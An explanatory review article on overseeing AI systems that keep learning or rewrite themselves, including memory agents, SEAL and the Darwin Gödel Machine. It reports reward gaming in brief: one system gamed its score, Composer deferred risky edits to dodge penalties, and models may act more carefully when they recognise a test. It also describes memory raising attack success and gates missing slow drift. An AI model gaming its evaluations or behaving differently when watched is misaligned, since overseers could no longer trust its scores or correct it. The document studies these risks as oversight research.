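# Evaluating and overseeing AI systems that change themselves, compared with fixed models

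## Fixed models, systems that keep learning, and the dispute over oversight

A language model computes text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A company that builds a product on such a model usually trains it, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and releases it, so people use the same model that was tested. Some newer systems change themselves by keeping notes on earlier work, writing their own tools, or continuing to train on what their users do, and a few research systems alter the procedure by which they learn. Researchers disagree about whether overseeing such systems requires new methods or only more frequent use of existing ones.

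### Train, freeze, evaluate, release

Freezing is the easiest of the four steps to overlook, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). When a government safety institute tests a model and writes a report before the model's release, the report is useful only because the developer releases the same model that the institute tested.

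Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it complies with 20 of them. Its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests or attacks that a system complies with) is 2%. This result for the tested system also applies to the product if the two are identical, or if somebody can show that the differences between them don't matter. A fixed model is one whose weights do not change between its evaluation and its use, so nobody has to show that differences in the weights don't matter.

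Developers do replace fixed models. They collect feedback, train a new version, and evaluate each new version before releasing it. But the model doesn't learn while people are talking to it.

Even with a fixed model, a test of the whole product can go out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation that it never updates the weights behind an existing model ID and releases any update under a new ID. It also says that the infrastructure around the model, including the request router and the safety classifiers, can change over time.

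### The parts that change and the loop that changes them

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, write the state of a system at step *t* as

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t).$$

$\Theta_t$ stands for the system's weights. $M_t$ is its memory, which consists of notes, saved conversations and documents it can look up. $T_t$ is its set of tools (programs it can call) and skills (written instructions for particular jobs). $W_t$ is its workflow, or how it plans, acts, checks its work and passes parts of a job to other models. Together they make up the persistent state, which is everything that outlasts a session and can shape later behaviour. An update is one committed change to that state, a snapshot is a saved copy of the whole state at one moment, and the system's trajectory is the sequence $A_0, A_1, A_2, \ldots$.

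In this hypothetical example, which is close to products on the market, a developer sells a coding assistant to many software teams. For each team, the assistant keeps a plain-text file of notes, which it writes itself and reads at the start of every session. All the teams share one set of weights, and every Sunday night the developer trains those weights a little further on what users accepted, rejected or corrected during the week.

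Here is one turn of the loop that Chen and colleagues describe, as it would go for the notes. A programmer asks for a function that looks up customer records, and the assistant writes one that queries the database directly. The record of what it did is the trace, $\tau_t$. Then comes feedback, $f_t$: the programmer rejects the code and types that the team always goes through its access layer. From the trace and the feedback the system proposes a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t$, which might hold a broad note ("never query a database directly"), a narrower one about customer records, and the option of changing nothing. A selection step picks one candidate, $\delta_t$. The final step commits the choice (it can also revise, ignore or quarantine it), which gives

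$$A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t),$$

where $U$ is the operation that applies the change. The next session starts from $A_{t+1}$.

The update rule is the procedure that turns experience and feedback into updates, and the evaluator is whatever does the scoring. The assistant has two such loops. The loop that updates its notes takes seconds and can run without human involvement. The loop that updates its weights takes a week and runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can stop it.

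Chen and colleagues split selection into two judgements: how useful a change will be, and whether there is evidence that it is safe and authorised. A change that passes the first may still fail the second. Suppose the assistant notes that the tests run faster with the login check switched off. That is true and harmless on the test machine, but if the assistant later applies the same note to the live product, it opens the customer records to anyone, even though nobody gave it malicious input. The survey's general finding is that legitimate stored information becomes unsafe when the system reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid.

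### Four cases

For a fixed model with no memory, $A_{t+1} = A_t$ at every step.

A model can also adapt temporarily within a session. Given a few examples in the conversation, it will pick up a team's notation or house style, but it loses what it picked up when the session ends. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient functions normally from moment to moment but cannot form new memories. For an evaluator, such a model is still fixed, but a long session may bring out behaviour that a short test misses.

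The coding assistant keeps what it learned. This is an example of continual learning, which means lasting change in a system's behaviour from experience gathered during use, whether the change is stored in weights, text or tools. The assistant's state changes but its update rule stays the same, because the developer decided once what counts as feedback and how much each Sunday's training may alter.

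In the remaining case the update rule or the evaluator changes as well. Imagine that the assistant could rewrite the criteria for which notes to keep, or decide for itself which user reactions count as approval. Evidence about how it learned last month would then be weak evidence about how it will learn next month. A self-modifying system is one that takes part in choosing or making changes to itself, and here the changes extend to how it learns. (Chen and colleagues use "self-evolving" more broadly, so that an agent which merely writes its own notes already qualifies.)

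Research systems have begun to approach this last case. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model its own 27 billion weights, a set of graded maths answers and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to itself and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model was doing what a training algorithm normally does. However, each session began from the original weights, so an edited model never edited itself again. The newspaper found no independent replication.

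Users also change in response to a system as it changes in response to them, which is called co-adaptation. If programmers learn that the coding assistant does best on small requests, they will send it small requests, and Sunday's training will then make it better at those but not at large ones.

### What people use now

Most released language models still have fixed weights, but the systems around them have grown. In a survey dated 2 October 2026, Chen and colleagues call deployed models "largely static". Knoche describes memory features as standard in both Claude and ChatGPT. The product summarises past conversations into a profile and gives the model that text when a new conversation starts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) describes this as a separate database that the model can consult while its weights stay frozen. Skills have also become a standard feature. Anthropic's release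 notes for 27 August 2026 describe a command that deletes a skill "together with all of its versions", which implies that developers on its platform keep and revise skills over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, that is, of choosing which text the model sees.

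At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, is a clear exception. It began training on its users' behaviour with Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor called the approach unusual because it releases new models to users many times a day and trains on their responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), report doing something similar with Composer, the company's coding model. They turn user reactions into a reward signal, adjust all the weights, and release a new version as often as every five hours, compared with every week for the invented assistant.

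So part of the dispute concerns the future and part concerns products already on sale. The Oxford post, which predates the Composer one, describes continual learning at scale in frontier models as "pretty far" off. It also considers only changes to weights, and excludes memory on the ground that a bad document can be deleted but a bad lesson can't be reliably removed from the weights. Under the wider definition, which includes changes to text and tools, a great many people already use systems that learn.

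### The claim: evaluations expire and safety training loses the last word

The Oxford post argues that an evaluation of a model that keeps learning has a half-life. Each interaction may change the model slightly, and after enough of them the evaluators' report no longer describes the system people are using.

Its most persuasive example is a coding assistant that refuses a request to exploit a vulnerability. The user objects that she is a security professional and needs the exploit for a test. Such users are usually telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will pick up the pattern that people who push back tend to be legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it will refuse less, although nobody attacked it or decided that it should. The post also suggests that the assistant might absorb knowledge of exploits from honest researchers, so that the old capability tests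 understate what it can do, or that it might come to recognise the style of a test and behave more carefully during one. These are thought experiments without measurements.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she first gave in 2025 and updated in February 2026, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan argues that current safety methods are poorly suited to models that keep learning. The methods assume a static model, developers apply them before release, and they cost too much to repeat continually. They include the tests behind a model card (the document that reports a model's capabilities and risks) and the reinforcement learning that gives a model its good behaviour. Chan suggests that classifiers that screen traffic during use might still work, and so might metamorphic testing, which checks that a relation between answers holds even when the right answer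 has changed. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. She thinks such methods are probably not sufficient, and says that nobody had yet applied them to continual learning. She took up the problem again at the ICML conference, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026).

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), the third post in a sequence on the forum LessWrong, makes a different argument, based on the order of training. Usually a model first acquires its general abilities, then the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, and no further training follows that could overwrite this. The post calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. Safety work loses that advantage when a system keeps learning on the job, because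 the later learning rewards whatever gets the work done. The post compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

Precautions taken much earlier also become less effective when developers no longer have the final say over what a system learns. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but a system that learns during use may encounter it later and retain it. Audits before release are similarly limited, because testers can fill a system's memory with invented notes but can't easily fake months of notes in which one event led to another.

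According to the post, the risks are much worse when updates are unbounded, so that the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests, and when people cannot read the updates. The post is "cautiously optimistic" that ordinary audits will be enough for bounded updates in text.

### The reply: every version is a fixed model

A learning system is in a definite state at any given moment, so its developer can copy that state, stop the copy from learning, and test it with every method that exists for fixed models. If the developer also holds back each update until the new version has passed, the version in use is always one that has been tested. On this view, a line of fixed models was already a slow learning system, because the company collected feedback, trained, tested and released a new model perhaps twice a year. Doing this weekly changes the schedule and the cost,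 but the logic of testing stays the same.

Composer shows that a rapidly updated model can still be tested before each release. Cursor runs every new version through its evaluation suites and deploys it only if there are no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues mention no safety tests among these, but nothing in the design rules them out. Developers can also still do the final training before each deployment. The LessWrong post suggests a small dose of character training before each daily redeployment, and predicts that companies with a freely learning internal system would release tested snapshots of it. Fast learning also helps, since a developer who finds a fault can train it away within days.

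Another approach is to let the safeguards learn too. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) proposes an external safety layer for agents, which adapts to what happens in use. Under its rules, experience from a task becomes available only after that task has finished, so the layer adapts one task late. The layer is also a second learning system that someone has to evaluate.

The reply seems basically right for weights that a developer updates in batches. It runs into difficulties in other cases, most obviously because of the amount of testing required. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year. The coding assistant's weights need only 52 tests a year, which is manageable if a test takes less than a week. But the assistant's state also includes notes, and each of 1,000 teams has its own. Even if every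 team's notes changed only on Sundays, there would be 52,000 combinations of weights and notes a year, and in fact the notes change all day. The developer can sensibly test the weights with a sample of typical notes, but can then no longer claim that the system tested is the same as the system used.

Chan also points out that a model tested repeatedly on the same evaluations may overfit to them, especially if the results feed back into what it learns. Testing a frozen copy avoids the most direct form of this, because the copy learns nothing during the test. But the developer still chooses which versions to keep by their scores on that test, week after week, which can also cause overfitting.

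A gate that compares each new version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. If a gate rejects any version more than 1% worse than its predecessor, and each version is 0.5% worse, every version passes. At a version every five hours there are about 34 in a week, and $0.995^{34} \approx 0.84$, a loss of 16%. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training large models, requires evaluation to establish what changed relative to the starting checkpoint as well as how capable the final model is. Testing a fixed model built from scratch doesn't involve this comparison. For the coding assistant, meeting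 this requirement means keeping the version that passed the first full evaluation and measuring every Sunday's candidate against it as well as against last week's.

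## Listing what the system can change

To compare this Sunday's coding assistant with the version that passed its first full evaluation, the developer needs a complete copy of each. If the developer saved the weights but not the teams' notes, it would be comparing two systems that nobody used. So the evaluator's first task is to list everything about the system that can change.

For a fixed model the list is short, and a version number covers most of it. The list used to be almost as short for learning systems. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that continual learning researchers long assumed three things: that learning happened in a training stage before release, that its results went into the weights, and that they got there by gradient-based training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. All three assumptions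 now have exceptions, so an evaluator who lists only the weights may miss much of what a system has learned.

### Seven questions for each component

For every component on the list, the evaluator asks:

1. Who or what proposes a change?
2. Who approves it, if anyone does?
3. How often does the component change?
4. Are the changes legible?
5. Are they bounded?
6. Which copies of the system share the component?
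7. Can somebody undo a change, and what remains if they do?

The same party often proposes and approves a change. When the coding assistant writes a note, it commits the note in the same step, and nobody else looks at it. A mistake affects every team that shares the change, which is one team for a note and all 1,000 for the Sunday training.

An update is legible if a person can read it and understand what it will do, and opaque otherwise. A note in plain text is usually legible, but a list of changes to several billion weights is opaque.

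An update is bounded if it cannot carry the system further than a set limit from the version that passed its tests. As with the gate that misses a slow decline, a limit on the size of each step is not enough. Let $d(A, A')$ be the share of test requests on which two versions of a system answer differently. If no single update may change more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers, then after $n$ updates the developer knows only that

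$$d(A_0, A_n) \le n\varepsilon.$$

To bound the total change, the developer has to set a fixed limit on $d(A_0, A_{t+1})$, and even that covers only the kinds of request in the test. Restricting where the assistant can make changes is weaker still, because a rule that it may write only to its notes file doesn't stop it from writing "skip the login check" there.

### Written memory

*Agent Workflow Memory*, a method for agents that operate websites, is a simple example of learning through text. As *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes it, the agent has a language model and a text memory, which at first holds only the documentation of built-in actions such as clicking and typing. When the agent finishes a task, it has a record of the instruction and of each step, meaning what it saw and what it did. An induction module $I$ takes a set of these records, $\mathcal{E}$, and extracts workflows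 from them:

$$I(\mathcal{E}) \to \mathcal{W}.$$

The workflows $\mathcal{W}$ go into the memory and guide the agent on later tasks. An agent that has bought shoes from several shops might have a workflow that covers searching, choosing a size and paying but omits the shops' names.

*ReasoningBank* (2025) stores strategies drawn from failures as well as successes. It reports consistently better performance and less redundant exploration. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the workflow library stays compact because it grows with the variety of workflows, whereas ReasoningBank's store grows quickly with experience and gives the model much more text to read. The larger store is also harder for people to inspect, even if every entry is in plain English, because a person can check fifty workflows but will not check ten thousand strategies.

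*Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on simulated household tasks. The weights stayed fixed, but the system could revise its harness, which is everything around the model: prompts, memory, skills, and the rules for choosing which of these to use. The system worked through six categories of task in turn, with ten practice episodes in each. It succeeded on 47.1% of the test episodes with a fixed harness, and on 61.7% or 63.0% with a harness it could revise, depending on how strictly the experimenters limited the updates.

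To enforce the bound, one module proposed a new harness and a separate module decided whether to commit it. The deciding module kept a set of earlier examples and counted how many of them the current harness solved and the new one failed. When no such losses were allowed, the system reached 61.7%, and its success rate on earlier categories ended on average 2.6 points below its best. Removing the limit raised the result only slightly, to 63.0%, but the success rate on earlier categories then ended on average 10.9 points below its best.

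It still didn't prevent all forgetting, because the saved examples were only a sample. If the budget is above zero, such a rule limits only the loss from each update, so with 100 saved examples and a budget of two, fifty updates could lose all of them.

Kang and colleagues also give a reason to list the whole harness and save it as one version. An update to one component can break behaviour that seemed to depend on another. For example, a new memory can change which evidence the model sees for an old query, and an edit to a skill can change how the model uses a tool.

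### Weights trained on self-written data

SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changes its weights by training on text that it writes for itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage $C$ and writes a "self-edit" $SE$, here a list of things the passage implies. Ordinary training on that text then turns the weights $\theta$ into new weights:

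$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE),$$

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

A slower loop runs around this one and teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues trained three separate copies of the model on each self-edit, for a total of 750 short training runs, and scored the copies on the questions. They kept the best self-edit for each passage and trained the model to write more like it. They then repeated the procedure once.

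Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7% before the slower loop had improved them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of the loop. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. When the model had to learn 200 passages at once, its improved notes gave 43.8% and GPT-4.1's gave 39.4%.

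A column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that in another SEAL experiment, a model with a billion weights went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. Zweiger and colleagues had picked the eight puzzles in the set because a model of this size could solve them with the right training settings. SEAL's task was to choose those settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. It made five attempts at each puzzle, and 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before the slower loop had trained it. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight. So SEAL learned to configure its own training, but the experiment doesn't show that it could solve 70% of such puzzles in general.

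For the inventory, anyone can read SEAL's self-edits, but no one can read what they do to the weights. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages and let it edit itself after each one, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. A reviewer who read the self-edit for the eighth passage would have found nothing wrong with it, and no sign that it would damage what the model knew about the first.

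SEAL partly changes how it learns. Its slower loop changes how the model writes training data, which is part of the procedure that turns experience into updates. The training operation that receives the data and settings is fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure a system uses to try to improve itself, which could in principle be arbitrary code, but SEAL produces only training data and settings.

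SEAL does not change its evaluator. The questions and reference answers came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4.1 marked the model's answers. Zweiger and colleagues regard the reliance on existing questions as a limitation, since most text doesn't come with them, and suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage in view. That would be a much deeper change than it sounds, because the model would then write both the notes and the test questions, and could earn a reward by making the questions easy.

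### An agent that rewrites its own code

In a theoretical design called the Gödel machine, a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that tests rewrites instead of proving that they will help.

The system starts with one coding agent, a frozen language model with a small body of Python code that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with higher scores as parents, and less likely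 to pick those that already have many children. In the main experiment, 51.3% of new agents passed the check for entering the archive. The system discarded the rest because they had lost the ability to edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a human engineer might make, such as letting the agent view a file by line numbers instead of all at once, or having it make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

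Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, so that improved agents never worked on their successors, SWE-bench performance reached 39.0%. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, performance reached 23.0%. The pattern on Polyglot was similar, and three runs of the full system there had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, much smaller than the gaps between the designs.

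How much the new code helps depends on the model that runs it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the code evolved on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the code evolved on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. If a developer changes an agent's model, test results for the old combination may therefore be a poor guide to how the new one performs.

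The code is legible, and the archive makes every change reversible. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits, but nothing restricts how far the code can depart from the starting agent's, because Python can express any program. They warn that repeated rewriting could produce logic too complex for people to follow, so code that is legible at first may not stay legible.

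The system's evaluators need separate entries in the inventory. The benchmarks stayed the same, and the system could not alter how it picked parents or maintained the archive. But the best agents picked their best attempt by asking another model to compare the attempts, and the system wrote this judging step and could rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues also describe the permitted changes in two ways. Their safety discussion confines them to the agent's own Python code, while their ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses", which normally means the code that runs and scores tests. This may be loose wording, but anyone compiling the inventory has to settle which description is right, particularly since the system gamed its score in one experiment.

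Some other systems can change more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as designs in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Changes made mid-task leave no natural pause in which to run a test.

### Methods, evaluators and the edge of the system

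*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes the rules that govern what a system does, the mechanisms that alter those rules, and the criteria that decide which alterations to keep. In ordinary training, the weights are the rules, the training algorithm is the mechanism, and the measure of error is the criterion. Under this scheme, Agent Workflow Memory changes rules, SEAL changes rules and some of its mechanism, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code it uses to rewrite itself. None of the three replaces its criterion for keeping changes, and Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an AI system that does.

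The distinction matters because a better method helps only if the criterion is right. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate several variants of themselves, keep the best and learn from there. Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but if the evaluator's target is wrong, the agents move towards the wrong behaviour faster while their measured score keeps improving. This is a mathematical result about simplified agents, with no experiment behind it, but it gives a reason to examine a system's evaluator before judging the system by its rate of improvement.

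Koch also argues that some criterion must stay fixed during any definite decision to keep a change. If a system replaces its old criterion, the decision to accept the replacement rested on either the old criterion or something else. For the inventory, an evaluator can ask what stayed fixed while the system judged the change, and who controls that fixed part.

Whether a system modifies *itself* depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, a model might write the training code for its successor, a kind of work that developers have begun to measure. If the system is the model alone, it is a fixed model, because it has produced a text file and its own weights are unchanged. If the system is the developer's whole pipeline, including the model, the code, the computers and the staff who start the training run, it has used its own output to change itself. Both descriptions are correct. Koch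 requires only that people state which boundary they are using and keep to it, and adds that drawing a wider boundary doesn't make the original model any more self-modifying.

The wide boundary is safer for oversight. If the evaluator tests only the model, the training code that the model wrote may go unexamined, even though that code will shape the system people use next year. With the wide boundary, the inventory can record human involvement in its answers about who proposes and who approves changes. Those answers can distinguish an engineer who reads every line of the training code from one who clicks "run" without looking, although both are inside the pipeline.

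Nobody can tell by reading an opaque update whether it has changed what the system does or how it learns. Koch proposes a test on new tasks. If only the behaviour has changed, the system should learn these tasks much as it would have before, but if the learning procedure has changed, it should learn many of them differently. The coding assistant's developer could count how many corrections the assistant needs before it picks up an unfamiliar team's conventions, and repeat the count after each Sunday's training.

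### Will text be enough?

The inventory would be much easier to keep if systems learned only by writing text. In February 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would become clear within the year. He reasoned that companies release better models every few months, so anyone who trains lessons into a model's weights must either repeat the work for each new model or stay a version behind.

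Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reached a similar view that month from using coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 would search his earlier projects and find, for instance, that a dataset had needed a non-obvious preparation step two months before. A software engineer learns such details over weeks on the job, and Ball thought agents could gain this knowledge without a new architecture.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, argues that roughly 90% of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life. He puts the chance that people will build AI with broadly similar algorithms at well over 50%. Such a system would have no separate training stage and would learn the same way before and after release, by changing the part that does the thinking. Adding a notes file to a frozen model would not replace this kind of learning. Byrnes considers such continual learning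 bad for safety, partly because even people can't reliably bind their future selves to their present values.

Mowshowitz and Ball seem to be talking about learning the habits and quirks of a job, while Byrnes seems to be talking about a mind that keeps developing for as long as it runs. The main question is whether a system can write down, and later use, ideas that have no basis in its weights. SEAL offers a little evidence on both sides. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand when it had them in view, so keeping the text available would have worked for those facts. On the eight puzzles, though, the model solved none with the worked examples in view, but often succeeded after training on them. That test used a very small model and hand-picked puzzles, so it doesn't settle much.

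If text is enough, overseers can read, restrict and delete what a system has learned, and test the frozen model underneath by the usual methods. If open-ended learning needs weight changes, they can no longer read, restrict or delete the lessons, and must rely on testing behaviour and restoring old copies. Mowshowitz and Ball are probably right about most products of the next few years, but Cursor already trains weights on its users' behaviour, and a system can combine text and weight changes. Samuel Hammond, another writer on AI policy, expects systems that hold recent experience in temporary memory and then compile it into a small weight change, which developers check against the old model. In such a system, a lesson that somebody could read and delete may move into the weights within days, so the inventory has to record where lessons move as well as where they start.

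### The coding assistant's inventory

In the table below, the assistant's developer defines the system as the assistant, the training pipeline and the users whose reactions are used in training. The assistant's tools and workflow change only when engineers release a new version.

The list shows two effects that the developer didn't intend. The developer wrote fixed instructions telling the assistant what to record in its notes, but the assistant also reads the notes when it decides what to record. A note such as "ignore corrections from contractors" therefore changes the update rule, although it looks like any other note. To keep the rule fixed, the developer would have to block notes about note-taking. The notes can also affect the weights. If a bad note leads to bad code and some users accept the code, the assistant learns from their acceptance in Sunday's training. Deleting the note on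 Monday removes it from one team's file but doesn't undo its effect on the weights, which all the teams share.

| Component | Who proposes | Who approves | How often | Legible? | Bounded? | Who shares it | Undoing a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (method) | The assistant | Nobody | Many times a day | Yes, one note at a time | No | One team | Delete the note; its effect on the weights remains |
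| Weights (method) | The training run | The developer, after tests | Every Sunday | No | Only if the developer tests against the first evaluated version | All teams | Restore an earlier copy; nobody can reliably remove a single lesson |
| Tools and workflow (method) | Engineers | The developer | At each release | Yes | No fixed limit | All teams | Reinstall the earlier version |
| Instructions for writing notes (update rule) | Engineers, and the assistant through notes about notes | The developer for the instructions; nobody for the notes | Rarely for the instructions; any day for the notes | Yes | No | All teams for the instructions; one team for the notes | Restore the instructions, then recheck notes written in the meantime |
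| Training recipe (update rule) | Engineers | The developer | Rarely | Yes, but not its effect on the weights | No fixed limit | All teams | Restore the recipe and retrain |
| User reactions (evaluator) | Users | Nobody | Constantly | Comments yes, clicks hardly | No | Pooled from all teams | Leave them out of later training; earlier training remains |
| Acceptance test for new weights (evaluator) | Engineers | The developer | When engineers revise it | Yes | No fixed limit | All teams | Restore the old test and rerun it on every version accepted since |

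## Testing safety before and after the system learns

With a complete inventory, the coding assistant's developer can save the whole system and run the simplest safety test for a system that learns. The developer makes two copies, lets one work and learn as usual for a month, and keeps the other, the frozen copy, in its starting state. The developer then stops the first copy from learning, sends both the same harmful requests and compares their attack success rates.

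### What the frozen copy is for

Comparing this month's result with last month's, without retesting the frozen copy, can mislead the developer because the test may have changed in the meantime, for example if a new version of the grading model is stricter. Suppose the assistant complied with 2% of the requests at the start of the month and 6% at the end, and the frozen copy, retested that same day, complied with 3%. Learning then accounts for three of the four extra percentage points, and the change in the test accounts for the other one.

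A frozen copy matters even more when evaluators score a system on its real work, because the work changes too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent work through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also did so for a copy with no memory, since the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive. To hold the test constant, the researchers rebuilt the agent's memory from the first 200 messages, then the first 400, and so on. They tested the agent with each saved memory on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything from them. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the copy without memory had answered the same request safely and the unsafe content came from the memory. This count leaves out any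 violations that a memory prevented, so it doesn't measure the net effect.

The tasks used for learning and for testing must not overlap. If the coding assistant has already seen a test request, its notes may include an instruction to refuse it, and the assistant will look safer than it is. If the notes contain a working answer instead, the assistant will look more dangerous than it is. Either way, the developer learns little about how it handles new requests.

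### Learning from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly clean version of this comparison in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They kept the weights of seven models fixed, changed only a text memory, and had the agents learn only from harmless tasks. In the offline version, the agents used Agent Workflow Memory to extract workflows from 812 web tasks, and the memory then stayed fixed during the tests. The tests were 100 harmful requests to a web-browsing agent and 657 web cases from a broader set of agent safety tests. In a simulated home, the agents learned from 269 harmless chores and then received 269 hazardous instructions.

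The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after learning, for five of the seven models.

| Model | Browser requests | Broader web cases | Household hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
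| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons across the seven models and three tests. It rose by 6 to 14 points on the browser requests, 3 to 12 in the home, and 2 to 7 on the broader web cases, where the smallest rise was about a dozen cases out of 657. In the online version, the agents used ReasoningBank and kept adding to their memory as they worked. Their attack success rates rose early and never returned to the starting level.

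Memories also make the prompt longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and padded the standing instructions to the same length. GPT-4o complied with 37% of the browser requests before learning, 51% with the memories and 38% with the padding, and the other four models in this check showed the same pattern. So the content of the memories seems to matter much more than their length. The control isn't perfect, because the padding added clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. In the home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 26.8% of the hazardous instructions with the padding and 30.1% with neither padding nor memories.

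Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a memory of completed tasks shows an agent how to act but never when to decline. Annotators read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response unsafe. In most of them, the memory had supplied either a general routine or a step, such as lighting something, that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Retrieving more memories at a time also made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

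In the home, however, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred because the memory had corrected the format of the agent's output, so that a plan that would previously have failed now worked. An attack success rate depends on both willingness and ability to do harm, and part of the measured loss of safety was a gain in competence. That gain still makes the system more dangerous, but evaluators can only distinguish it from greater willingness if they report refusals and completed harm separately.

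One remedy is to let the agent remember its refusals. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent experience from 50 harmful tasks that were not in the tests. Memories of refusing largely stopped the rise in attack success, even when the agent also had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

Harmless experience may have much less effect on another kind of harm, which agents do during innocent work. For example, a user might ask an agent to save a setup routine that sends private configuration files to an outside address. When a colleague asks for the standard setup weeks later, the agent follows the saved routine. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all running on one model, and compared them with agents that kept no skills.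 After learning from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, the agents did harm in an average of 13.1% of later innocent tasks. After learning from harmless tasks alone, they did so in 1.5%, and the rate for agents without skills stayed near zero. However, in a separate trial of two combinations, the rate was 16.0% without any malicious tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.5%.

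Mao and colleagues also built a filter that checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when it retrieves it. For one agent, the filter cut harm during innocent tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut completion of those tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version, which protects the useful steps in a skill, brought harm to 5.3% and completion to 52.0%. A control version that judged skills only by their usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so most of the safety gain did not depend on looking for unsafe content.

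### One component at a time

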